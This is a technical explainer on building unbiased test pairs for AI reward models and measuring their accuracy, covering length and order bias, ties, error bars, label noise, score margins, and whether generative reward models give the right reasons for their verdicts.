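Taking both answers from one model removes the difference in author, but the answers can still differ in length. PPE's results include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently picks the longer answer. It gets 50% of the mathematics pairs right, as expected if length and correctness are unrelated, but only 31% of the coding pairs, so the wrong program is usually the longer one. Picking the shorter answer would get about 69% of the coding pairs right, more than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the same table. Testers can detect this problem by running a length-only rule on the finished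 pairs, which takes little compute. If the rule scores far from 50%, they can go back to the sampled answers and choose pairs that are closer in length.

It also matters which model wrote each answer. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers by eight models to 977 prompts and found that they slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives. A reward model built on Llama would therefore do slightly better when Llama wrote only the correct answer, and slightly worse when it wrote only the incorrect one. Having one model write all the answers to a question avoids this. For their factuality questions, however, Malik and colleagues found no clear difference in difficulty between using one model per question and mixing models, so a varied mixture may be enough. They required a single model for prompts with a constraint, such as ending every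 sentence with an emoji. Otherwise, a poor answer that met the constraint could be paired with a good one that didn't, and it wouldn't be clear which should win.

### Keeping test questions out of training

Developers who train and test a reward model on the same collection of pairs need to put all the pairs from a given question in either the training set or the test set. Suppose each question has five pairs, and the developer puts a random 20% of all pairs in the test set. For about 99.84% of test pairs (1 − 0.2⁴), at least one of the other four pairs from the same question will be in the training set. The reward model will then have been trained on that question with its correct answer marked as the better one, and it could score well by memorizing that answer.

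Near-copies, such as two word problems that differ only in the names or two paraphrases of one question, belong on the same side of the split too. If one model wrote all the wrong answers on both sides, a reward model can also learn patterns specific to that model's writing, so it helps to reserve the wrong answers from at least one source for the test set.

The developer has less control over what the underlying language model saw before it became a reward model. RM-Bench, RewardMATH and PPE all reuse problems from MATH, a public dataset whose solutions have been online since 2021. Malik and colleagues instead took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased conversations between users and chatbots, with the users' consent. They also checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. This check matters when testing whether a reward model's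 score predicts how well a trained policy will do. If the policy's evaluation contains the same questions as the reward model's test, the two scores could rise together for that reason alone.

Even a test with fresh questions can become less reliable once it is public. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench and found that they correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for their own. They think some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

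### Choosing how hard the pairs should be

A test is no longer useful for comparing reward models once most of them score above 95%. The newer designs leave more room for improvement, but comparing scores across them requires knowing what a reward model would score by chance. The table gives the best results from the papers that introduced the tests in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. The tests are still in use. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) reports results on both RewardBench 2 and PPE.

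| Test | Size | Task | Score without skill | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 1,327 questions | One correct against one wrong, in nine combinations of style | 50% | 70.1% |
| PPE correctness set | 2,555 prompts | One correct against one wrong, five pairs per prompt | 50% | 69% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | One correct against three wrong, except in Ties | 25% | 84.1% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 1,000 responses | Judge one response against the answer key | 70.9% | 72.6% |

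Scores on RewardBench 2 vary widely by category. The best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on Focus, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question, but 66.3% on following precise instructions. Difficulty also depends more on the pairs than on the subject. An earlier Skywork model scored 93% on RewardBench but only 63% when Yan and colleagues tested it on pairs built from the ordinary VerifyBench set without giving it the answer key.

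VerifyBench-Hard uses responses that are hard to judge, chosen because language models disagreed about them. Yan and colleagues had 18 open models write about 1.45 million responses and five strong language models judge them against the answer key. They kept only responses on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these, and had people label them. After exclusions, 291 correct and 709 incorrect responses remained.

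A verifier that called every response wrong would be right 70.9% of the time, so the best score, GPT-4o's 72.6%, is barely an improvement on that rule. Because of how the responses were selected, either two or three of the five judges were right on each one, so their average accuracy has to lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are in general. Their published average is 61%, presumably because some verdicts changed when the models were run again. GPT-4o had no part in the selection, so this limit didn't apply to it, and comparing it with the five judges on this set is unfair to them.

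Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to pairs in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They first rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and two answers to the same prompt, they then calculate

D = | [A(answer 1) − A(answer 2)] − [B(answer 1) − B(answer 2)] |

If reward model A scores two answers 0.8 and 0.3 while reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, their disagreement D is |0.5 − (−0.3)| = 0.8. The researchers rewrote questions from six public benchmarks to make them unfamiliar, drew 1,000 of them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 possible pairings of ten reward models, they kept the ten answer pairs with the largest D. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer was better in each of the 450 pairs. This saves labelling effort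 because nobody has to judge the thousands of answer pairs on which the reward models agree.

The ranking differed greatly from that of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. An older Skywork model built on Gemma 2 27B came first with 91.6%. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well some reward models handle new material.

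Agreement of 24.9% doesn't mean that the model ranks three pairs in four wrongly in ordinary use. When two reward models prefer different answers, one of them has to be wrong, so average agreement should be about 50%, and over all ten models it is 49.9%. The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives a few extreme scores, rescaling squeezes its other scores close together, so the pairs with the largest D will mostly be those on which its opponent has a strong preference. If strong preferences are usually right, such a model will often be judged wrong. The result also depends on Claude's judgement, because the prompts have no human labels.

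Pairs on which two reward models disagree are good for finding out which model is better where they differ, and for collecting failures worth studying. But to estimate how often a reward model is right, a tester needs pairs chosen without looking at any reward model's scores. Both sets can come from the same pool of answers, as long as the tester reports their results separately.

### The same pair built well and badly

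One example question is "A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 30 pencils. How many are left?" The correct answer is 138. Both wrong solutions below miscalculate 14 times 12 as 158.

| Version | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Built well | The school buys 14 × 12 = 168 pencils. It gives away 30, so 168 − 30 = 138 are left. Answer: 138 | The school buys 14 × 12 = 158 pencils. It gives away 30, so 158 − 30 = 128 are left. Answer: 128 |
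| Built badly | 14 × 12 − 30 = 138 | Let's solve this step by step. First, we find the total number of pencils: 14 boxes × 12 pencils = 158 pencils. Next, we subtract the 30 pencils that the school gave away: 158 − 30 = 128. Therefore, the school has **128 pencils** left. |

In the well-built pair, one model wrote both solutions in response to the same prompt and made the error itself. A person checked the arithmetic, and neither the question nor a version of it with other numbers appears in the reward model's training data. The solutions have the same length and layout, so a preference for a particular length or layout can't decide the ranking. Accuracy over many such pairs measures how well the reward model detects arithmetic errors, whether it checks the multiplication or computes the answer, 138, itself and checks only the last line.

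In the badly built pair, a person wrote the short, correct solution and a chatbot wrote the longer, incorrect one. A reward model that favors short answers ranks the pair correctly without checking the arithmetic. One that favors full explanations may rank it wrongly even if it detects the mistake, because the correct solution explains so little. If the whole test follows this pattern, the errors don't cancel out, and accuracy mostly measures how strongly the reward model favors short answers.

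## Computing the accuracy and its margin of error

Once the pairs are ready, the calculation is short. Suppose a test has N pairs, and pair i consists of a question xᵢ, a correct answer yᵢ⁺ and a wrong answer yᵢ⁻. Then

pairwise accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. Random scores give 50%.

Tests such as RewardBench 2 set one correct answer against several wrong ones. In the general formula that Shang and colleagues use, the correct answer has to score above the highest-scoring of K wrong answers:

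accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > maxₖ r(xᵢ, yᵢₖ⁻) ]

With random scores, each of the K + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, so chance accuracy is 1/(K + 1), or 25% with three wrong answers.

If its errors were independent, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would beat three wrong answers 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The real figure is usually higher because the three comparisons share one correct answer, as the nine comparisons in RewardMATH do. For example, random scores put the correct answer first 25% of the time, not 0.5³ = 12.5%. If the scores of correct and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, 90% on pairs would become about 78%. Whatever the distribution, the result lies between 70%, if no two comparisons fail together, and 90%, if all three always do.

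### Ties

Both formulas count a tie as an error. This hardly matters for scalar reward models, which rarely give two answers the same score, but generative models that rate answers on a short scale often produce ties. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate each answer ten times and averaged the ratings. Even after averaging, Sonnet tied on 27% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, and Haiku on 36%.

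Suppose a judge ties on 30% of pairs and ranks 80% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 56% if ties count as errors and 71% if each tie counts as half a point. Half a point is the average score from breaking a tie at random, so chance accuracy stays at 50%. When a judge rates one correct answer and three wrong ones, Malik and colleagues extend this rule by giving 0.5 if the correct answer is in a two-way tie for the top rating, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. The tie rate is worth reporting separately, because a policy can't learn which of two answers is better when both get the same reward.

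### One question by hand

Suppose a question has three correct answers, which score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and five wrong ones, which score 1.6, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0.

| Correct answer | Wrong answers it beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.6, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, −1.0 | 5 of 5 |
| 1.4 | 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, −1.0 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, −0.5, −1.0 | 3 of 5 |

The reward model scores the correct answer higher in 12 of 15 pairs, or 80%. The highest-scoring of the eight answers is correct, so a system that keeps only that answer gets this question right, for an accuracy of 100%. Only one of the three correct answers (33%) outscores all five wrong ones. If one correct answer and three wrong ones are drawn at random, the correct one scores highest 50% of the time. The same eight scores can therefore yield anything from 33% to 100%, depending on the test.

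The 80% is also the area under the curve (AUC) for this question, which *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. Calculating the AUC for each question shows variation that an overall average hides. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), the average AUC was 0.865 on coding problems and 0.597 on mathematics problems. The mathematics average is above chance, but the reward model did no better than chance on 30% of the mathematics problems.

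### Comparing scores between questions

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have no cut-off score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gives the correct answer to an easy question 5.0 and the wrong answer 4.0, and gives the correct answer to a hard question 1.0 and the wrong answer 0.0. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but any cut-off low enough to accept the correct answer to the hard question also accepts the wrong answer to the easy one. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

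Whether the difference in level matters for training depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two common algorithms. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. In the example, both questions then give +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one, so the difference in level disappears. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts this prediction as a baseline. Once the predictions are good, this also largely cancels any shift shared by all answers to a prompt.

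Subtracting the average also removes information about whether any of the answers is right. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO compares each answer with the other sampled answers, not with an absolute standard of correctness. If the policy writes four wrong answers that score 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0, the average is −0.1, and the update reinforces the first two. Rejecting all four would require a cut-off that works across questions.

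Developers also need scores that are comparable across prompts when they use a reward model to filter training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They selected the 30% of answers with the highest scores, then selected again after subtracting from each score the model's average score for a separate set of answers to the same prompt. The subtraction can't change pairwise accuracy, yet the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For five of the six models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of answers in one part of the dataset kept 46–60% in a related dataset. The practical effect is less clear, since a preliminary experiment found no difference between policies trained on the two selections.

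### Testing both orders

A generative reward model that reads both answers together may favor whichever comes first. If the test always lists the correct answer first, this preference inflates the model's accuracy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers changed the accuracy of one reward model, RRM-7B, from 75.8% to 29.6% on the instruction-following part of PPE.

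The remedy is to run every pair in both orders. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) did this in *FormalRewardBench* with 250 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical proofs, and gave credit only when the verdict was right in both orders.

| Model | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% |
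| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |

DeepSeek-Prover nearly always picks the first proof, so its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 52%, about chance. The stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on it, and one that always picks the first proof scores 0%. Claude's 59.8% is therefore 34.8 points above chance, not the 9.8 it would be if chance were 50%.

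The share of pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders is also almost exactly what we would expect if the two verdicts were unrelated, since 0.850 × 0.697 is 59.2%. Knowing that Claude was right in one order hardly helps predict whether it was right in the other. Ulusan and colleagues sampled the verdicts with some randomness, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Running the same order twice would show how much of it comes from sampling rather than order.

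### Error bars

A different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For n independent pairs and a measured accuracy p, the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 90% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about ±1.9 points. The formula is unreliable near 100%. For a perfect score on 50 pairs, it gives a margin of zero, even though a reward model with a 5% error rate would get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

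Pairs from the same question are not independent, because a reward model that scores one correct answer too low may misrank every pair that contains it. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how similar the results within a question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m pairs per question, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Ten pairs on each of 100 questions with ρ = 0.3 give a factor of √3.7, or 1.92, so the interval grows from ±1.9 to ±3.6 points. Those 1,000 pairs give the same precision as 270 independent ones. Restoring the ±1.9 interval would take 370 questions with ten pairs each.

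Testers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can calculate the standard error without it. If every question has the same number of pairs, they can calculate the accuracy for each question and use the spread of those figures, with n as the number of questions. Miller gives a formula for the general case. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, that formula gave a standard error three times as large as the simple formula did.

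When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy should account for the many pairs that are easy for both. Suppose one model scores 90% and the other 88% on 1,000 independent pairs. If only the first model is right on 50 pairs and only the second on 30, the difference is 2 points, ±1.7 points, and the first model is probably better. Treating the two results as separate samples would widen the margin to ±2.7 points, and the difference could easily be chance. Miller recommends the paired comparison wherever possible.

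### Averaging by task or by pair

A test with several tasks also needs a rule for combining their results. Averaging over all pairs gives larger tasks more weight, while averaging the task scores weights each task equally. Malik and colleagues average the task scores in RewardBench 2, where the Focus domain has 495 prompts and precise instruction following has 160. Each instruction-following prompt therefore counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt.

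The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5% over the six domains and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 78.4%. When each domain is weighted by its number of prompts, the Skywork model leads 84.4% to 80.4%, mainly because it does much better on Focus. A developer who knows roughly what mix of prompts the policy will train on can use that mix as the weights. Publishing the score for each task lets others apply their own weights.

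Accuracy on small tasks has a wide margin of error. The best overall model scored 66.3% on instruction following, which has only 160 prompts, so the margin is ±7.3 points. Because the overall score weights all tasks equally, much of that uncertainty carries over to it. Treating the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy gives this model's overall score of 84.1% a margin of about ±2 points, and the runner-up was 2.0 points behind.

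### Wrong labels in the test

The margin of error covers only the random variation in which pairs were sampled. If some of the test labels are wrong, adding more pairs narrows the interval around the wrong figure. Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between models. If 5% of the labels are flipped, a perfect reward model scores 95% and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 4.5.

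If the labels' error rate e is known, the true accuracy is (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). For example, a measured accuracy of 90.5% with e = 5% gives a true accuracy of 95%. The correction is sensitive to e. If e could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the true accuracy could be from 93% to 97%, a range as wide as the interval from 1,000 independent pairs. Testers can estimate e by having people recheck a random sample of the labels.

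The correction also assumes that label errors are unrelated to the reward model's errors. If the same faulty program labeled the training and test pairs, the reward model may have learned the program's mistakes. It could then score above 95% on a test with 5% wrong labels, and such a score would be a reason to suspect the labels.

### What accuracy hides about margins

A pair adds the same amount to accuracy whether the correct answer scores higher by 0.01 or by 5. A reward model that scores the correct answer higher by 0.1 in nine pairs and lower by 5 in the tenth has an accuracy of 90% and an average margin of −0.41.

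In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) shows that training can change margins much more than accuracy. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, after swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on up to half of the 160,800 training pairs. One set of models used DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other used Gemma 2 (two billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

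| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. Its average margin had already halved with 16.3% swapped, according to a curve fitted to the results. Gemma's margin halved at 32.6%.

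The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. If annotators prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2. If 30% of the labels are then swapped, the preferred answer is labeled better only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, and the best margin drops to 0.66. The ranking stays the same until half the labels are swapped, when the best margin is zero. With limited data, the weaker signal also leads to some extra ranking errors.

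Wu argues that accuracy barely reflects such damage. That is fair at 10%, where accuracy falls by 0.9 points, about the margin of error for 8,552 pairs. The falls at 20% and 30% are much larger than the margin of error, but to detect them developers need a comparison reward model trained on clean labels, which they seldom have.

Accuracy can also stay about the same while the model's preferences on individual pairs change. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model reversed its preference on 11.3% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals probably come from ordinary variation between training runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their own reward models with the same settings, the new versions ordered only 81–85% of pairs the same way as the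 originals.

A smaller margin isn't harmful in itself, because a developer can multiply all the scores by a constant or weaken the KL penalty. Wu therefore also tested best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the ranking. For each of 200 prompts, each reward model chose its highest-scoring answer from up to 64. Scores from the reward model trained on clean labels served as the reference reward. Choosing with that model improved the reference reward by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and reached zero at 50%, but accuracy was also at chance there, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Every reward model's own score for its chosen answer rose with the number of answers, as the highest score in a growing sample must.

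As more labels were swapped, the scores tracked length more closely. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped. It fell back to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores clustered near zero, but the rank correlation there was 0.39. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about length, so this tendency presumably came from the underlying language model or the training process. A reward model that has learned nothing about quality may therefore still shift a policy in a consistent direction.

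Raw average score margins are not comparable across reward models, because each model has its own scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured a bias of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, and attributed the gap to scale. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of that model's scores makes the margins easier to compare.

Researchers can also report accuracy at different margins. In *WildReward* (2026), accuracy on RM-Bench rose to 87% when the researchers kept only pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of the total. If accuracy doesn't rise with the margin, the reward model makes many of its mistakes by wide margins, and a policy gains the most reward from those mistakes. Shang and colleagues weight each ranking error by its likely harm to training.

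## Checking whether the score follows the reasoning, the final answer or the style

Even in the well-built pencil pair, a correct ranking doesn't show whether the reward model's score depends on the multiplication or only on the last line. To find out, a tester has to change one part of an answer at a time and see whether the score changes.

### Taking the pair apart

The most direct control combines each rationale with each final answer. The scores below are invented, for three imaginary reward models.

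| Reasoning | Final answer | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) | Model C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 30 = 138 | 138 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 30 = 138 | 128 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 14 × 12 = 158, 158 − 30 = 128 | 138 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 14 × 12 = 158, 158 − 30 = 128 | 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The ordinary test compares only the top row with the bottom row, and all three models rank those two correctly. Model A's score depends mostly on the final answer. Changing the answer moves the score by 1.9, while changing the reasoning moves it by 0.1. Model B's score depends mostly on the reasoning. Model C gives high scores whenever the reasoning and the final answer agree, even if both are wrong.

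Model C shows a weakness of this control. Pasting a different final answer under a rationale creates a contradiction, which may itself cause a low score. One remedy is flawed reasoning in which two mistakes cancel out, such as "14 × 12 = 158, 158 − 30 = 138". Sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer is harder to write in arithmetic, because correct steps lead to the correct answer. It is easier in sentiment analysis, where a reasonable argument can support the wrong label for a mixed review.

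The other controls remove or rewrite something. The next table shows invented results for one imaginary reward model.

| Change to the pairs | Accuracy (invented) | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| Keep only the question and final answers | 86% | The model can usually tell which final answer is right without a rationale |
| Keep only the final answers | 50% | Nothing about the final answers themselves gives the right one away |
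| Keep only the question and reasoning | 62% | The reasoning adds little |
| Remove the question | 75% | The model can often rank solutions without knowing what they are meant to solve |
| Paraphrase both answers | 89% | The exact wording hardly matters |
| Give the wrong answer a fuller style | 58% | Style often outweighs correctness |

High accuracy on final answers alone isn't necessarily a fault, because the reward model may have computed the answer from the question. If testers remove the question too, the model should have no way to tell which of two numbers is correct. Accuracy above 50% would then suggest a pattern in the data, such as the impossible zero-star ratings that Liao and colleagues' rule can produce. When testers keep only the reasoning, they also have to remove any line that states the final result.

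Another control is to change the question so that the other answer becomes correct. If the school gives away 40 pencils instead of 30, the answer is 128. A reward model that compares the bare answers with the question should then switch its preference from 138 to 128, rather than favour 138 in both versions.

Deleting text produces inputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, so a fall in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format. Replacing text with something equally fluent, as the crossed answers do, reduces this problem.

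### Removing the question or half of the solution

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran several of these controls on mathematics problems and measured how much each change moved a solution's score. Keeping only the boxed final answer moved the score most, especially on the harder problem sets, and removing the question moved it least. These figures don't show whether the ranking changed, since a deletion that lowers every score equally leaves the ranking intact.

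Their best-of-n experiments do test the ranking. A small policy, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four problem sets, for an outcome reward model and a process reward model.

| What the reward model received | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 24.8% | 24.8% |
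| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The outcome reward model kept 75% of its benefit when it received only the first half of a solution, and the process reward model kept 60%. The first half seldom contains the final answer, so neither model can have relied on the final answer alone.

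Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is internally consistent, since removing the question does little harm. But the harm isn't negligible, because doing so cut the outcome reward model's benefit by 29% and the process reward model's by 23%. With a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but selection had raised it by only 2.1 points.

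A solution also tends to repeat much of the question. For example, "The school buys 14 × 12 = 168 pencils. It gives away 30" contains every number needed to reconstruct the pencil problem. A reward model could infer the question from the solution and check the solution against it, so good performance without the question is weak evidence that the model ignores the question.

The results with a different question even suggest that the models use the question. When all eight solutions are paired with a question they don't answer, all eight are wrong, so a perfect reward model would have no reason to prefer the ones that solved the original problem. Its picks would be about as accurate as no selection, which is close to what happened. Replacing the numbers in the question also changed the scores considerably, as it should, because the old solution no longer fits.

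### Sorting solutions by process and answer

Crossed answers can look artificial, so testers may prefer to find natural ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several solutions to each problem in two mathematics datasets and one coding dataset. A symbolic solver or a run of the code determined whether each final answer was correct. Human raters, with help from arithmetic checkers and code execution, judged the intermediate steps separately. This produced four groups:

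| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid process | Near ideal | Near miss |
| Flawed process | Lucky guess | Fully bad |

The researchers then scored the solutions in each group with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B. The rewards correlated much more strongly with whether the answer was correct than with whether the reasoning was valid. Lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal solutions, and near misses scored about as low as fully bad ones.

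This is true by definition for the right-or-wrong reward, which is just the answer key. The finding about the two process reward models is more informative because they are meant to score the steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, since developers often select the good examples by their final answers and treat everything in a wrong solution as bad.

A low score for a near miss can be hard to interpret. If a solution is sound until a slip in its last line, a process reward model should give that line a low score. When the overall score is the lowest or last step score, the whole solution then scores badly even if the model scored every step correctly. Lucky guesses are a clearer test, because a high score for one means that the reward model missed a flaw or gave it too little weight.

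### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Another way to check a generative reward model's judgment is to examine the reasons it writes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with reference explanations on three existing tests. In HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, annotators had explained their choices, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro combined their explanations into a single reference. The other two tests, RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of PPE, had no explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro received the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it.

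To check a judgment, Gemini 3 Pro first extracted the decisive reasons from the reference, such as a factual error in one answer. It then decided whether the tested model had identified them. A model that praised the layout when the reference named a calculation error failed the check. Lai and colleagues call the share of correct verdicts that fail "spurious correctness". These are some of the results on HelpSteer3:

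| Model | Correct verdict | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Correct verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Lai and colleagues call the last column fidelity. It equals accuracy multiplied by the share of correct verdicts that pass the check. Across these models, accuracy varies by only 4 points, but fidelity varies by 43.

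Gemini 3 Pro's own result deserves little weight, because it wrote the references and did the checking. There can also be several good reasons for a preference, and a model that gives a valid reason not included in the reference still fails. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models from different companies rarely fail, which suggests the decisive reasons are usually clear. It could also mean that strong models tend to explain things in similar ways.

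They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B, using the same settings. The two reward models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three tests. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

Across seven reward models, the policy's average benchmark score correlated at 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.95 with fidelity. That gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six, all versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity's clearest advantage is therefore in detecting the one reward model that did serious damage, which is valuable but only a single case. Among the other six, one version of Qwen3-14B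 had lower fidelity than the original (40.1% against 44.5%) but produced a slightly better policy.

### How closely the reasons match human ones

Wang and colleagues, whose test exposed the difference between o3 and o3-mini, used a stricter measure. They had GPT-5 split human annotators' explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points and kept the examples with three to seven. Each tested model listed five reasons, and another language model matched them to the human points. One reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times. The result, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the model found:

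rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human points)

The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. The measure is partly responsible, because a model limited to five reasons can match at most 71% of seven human points. A model also loses credit for leaving out a minor point, whereas Lai and colleagues ask only about the decisive ones. This helps explain why Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 rarely fail Lai and colleagues' test but miss more than half of the human reasons in the other.

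The ranking of models seems fairly stable. Scores from two different matching models agreed almost perfectly (r² = 0.98). The ranking on creative writing, where different people supplied the reasons, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the original. Agreement between matching models shows that the matching is repeatable, but not that the human reasons are complete.

Both measures also rely on what the model writes, and the model could choose an answer for its length and then write a convincing explanation. The only way to detect this is to change the answers, for example by lengthening the shorter one, and check whether the verdict changes.

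### Training on verdicts alone

Developers often train generative reward models by rewarding each correct verdict, whatever reasons the model gives. Three papers compare this with training that also rewards good reasons: the paper by Lai and colleagues, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose model is called STEP-GRM. All the figures are from HelpSteer3.

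| Model and measure | Before | Trained on verdicts alone | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align 14B: accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align 14B: spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RightDiff: accuracy | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| RightDiff: spurious correctness | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| STEP-GRM: accuracy | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| STEP-GRM: consistency with reference evaluations | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |

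In each case, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy while the reasons got worse, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed. The pattern did not hold for Lai and colleagues' 8B model on HelpSteer3, where accuracy stayed the same and spurious correctness fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. The two papers by Chen and colleagues are not fully independent, because they share a lead author and most of their training data.

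The improvements from training on reasons may come partly from practice, because the models learned to match reference explanations written by a language model and were then tested on how well they matched similar ones. The gains in accuracy don't have this problem, because accuracy was measured against human verdicts.

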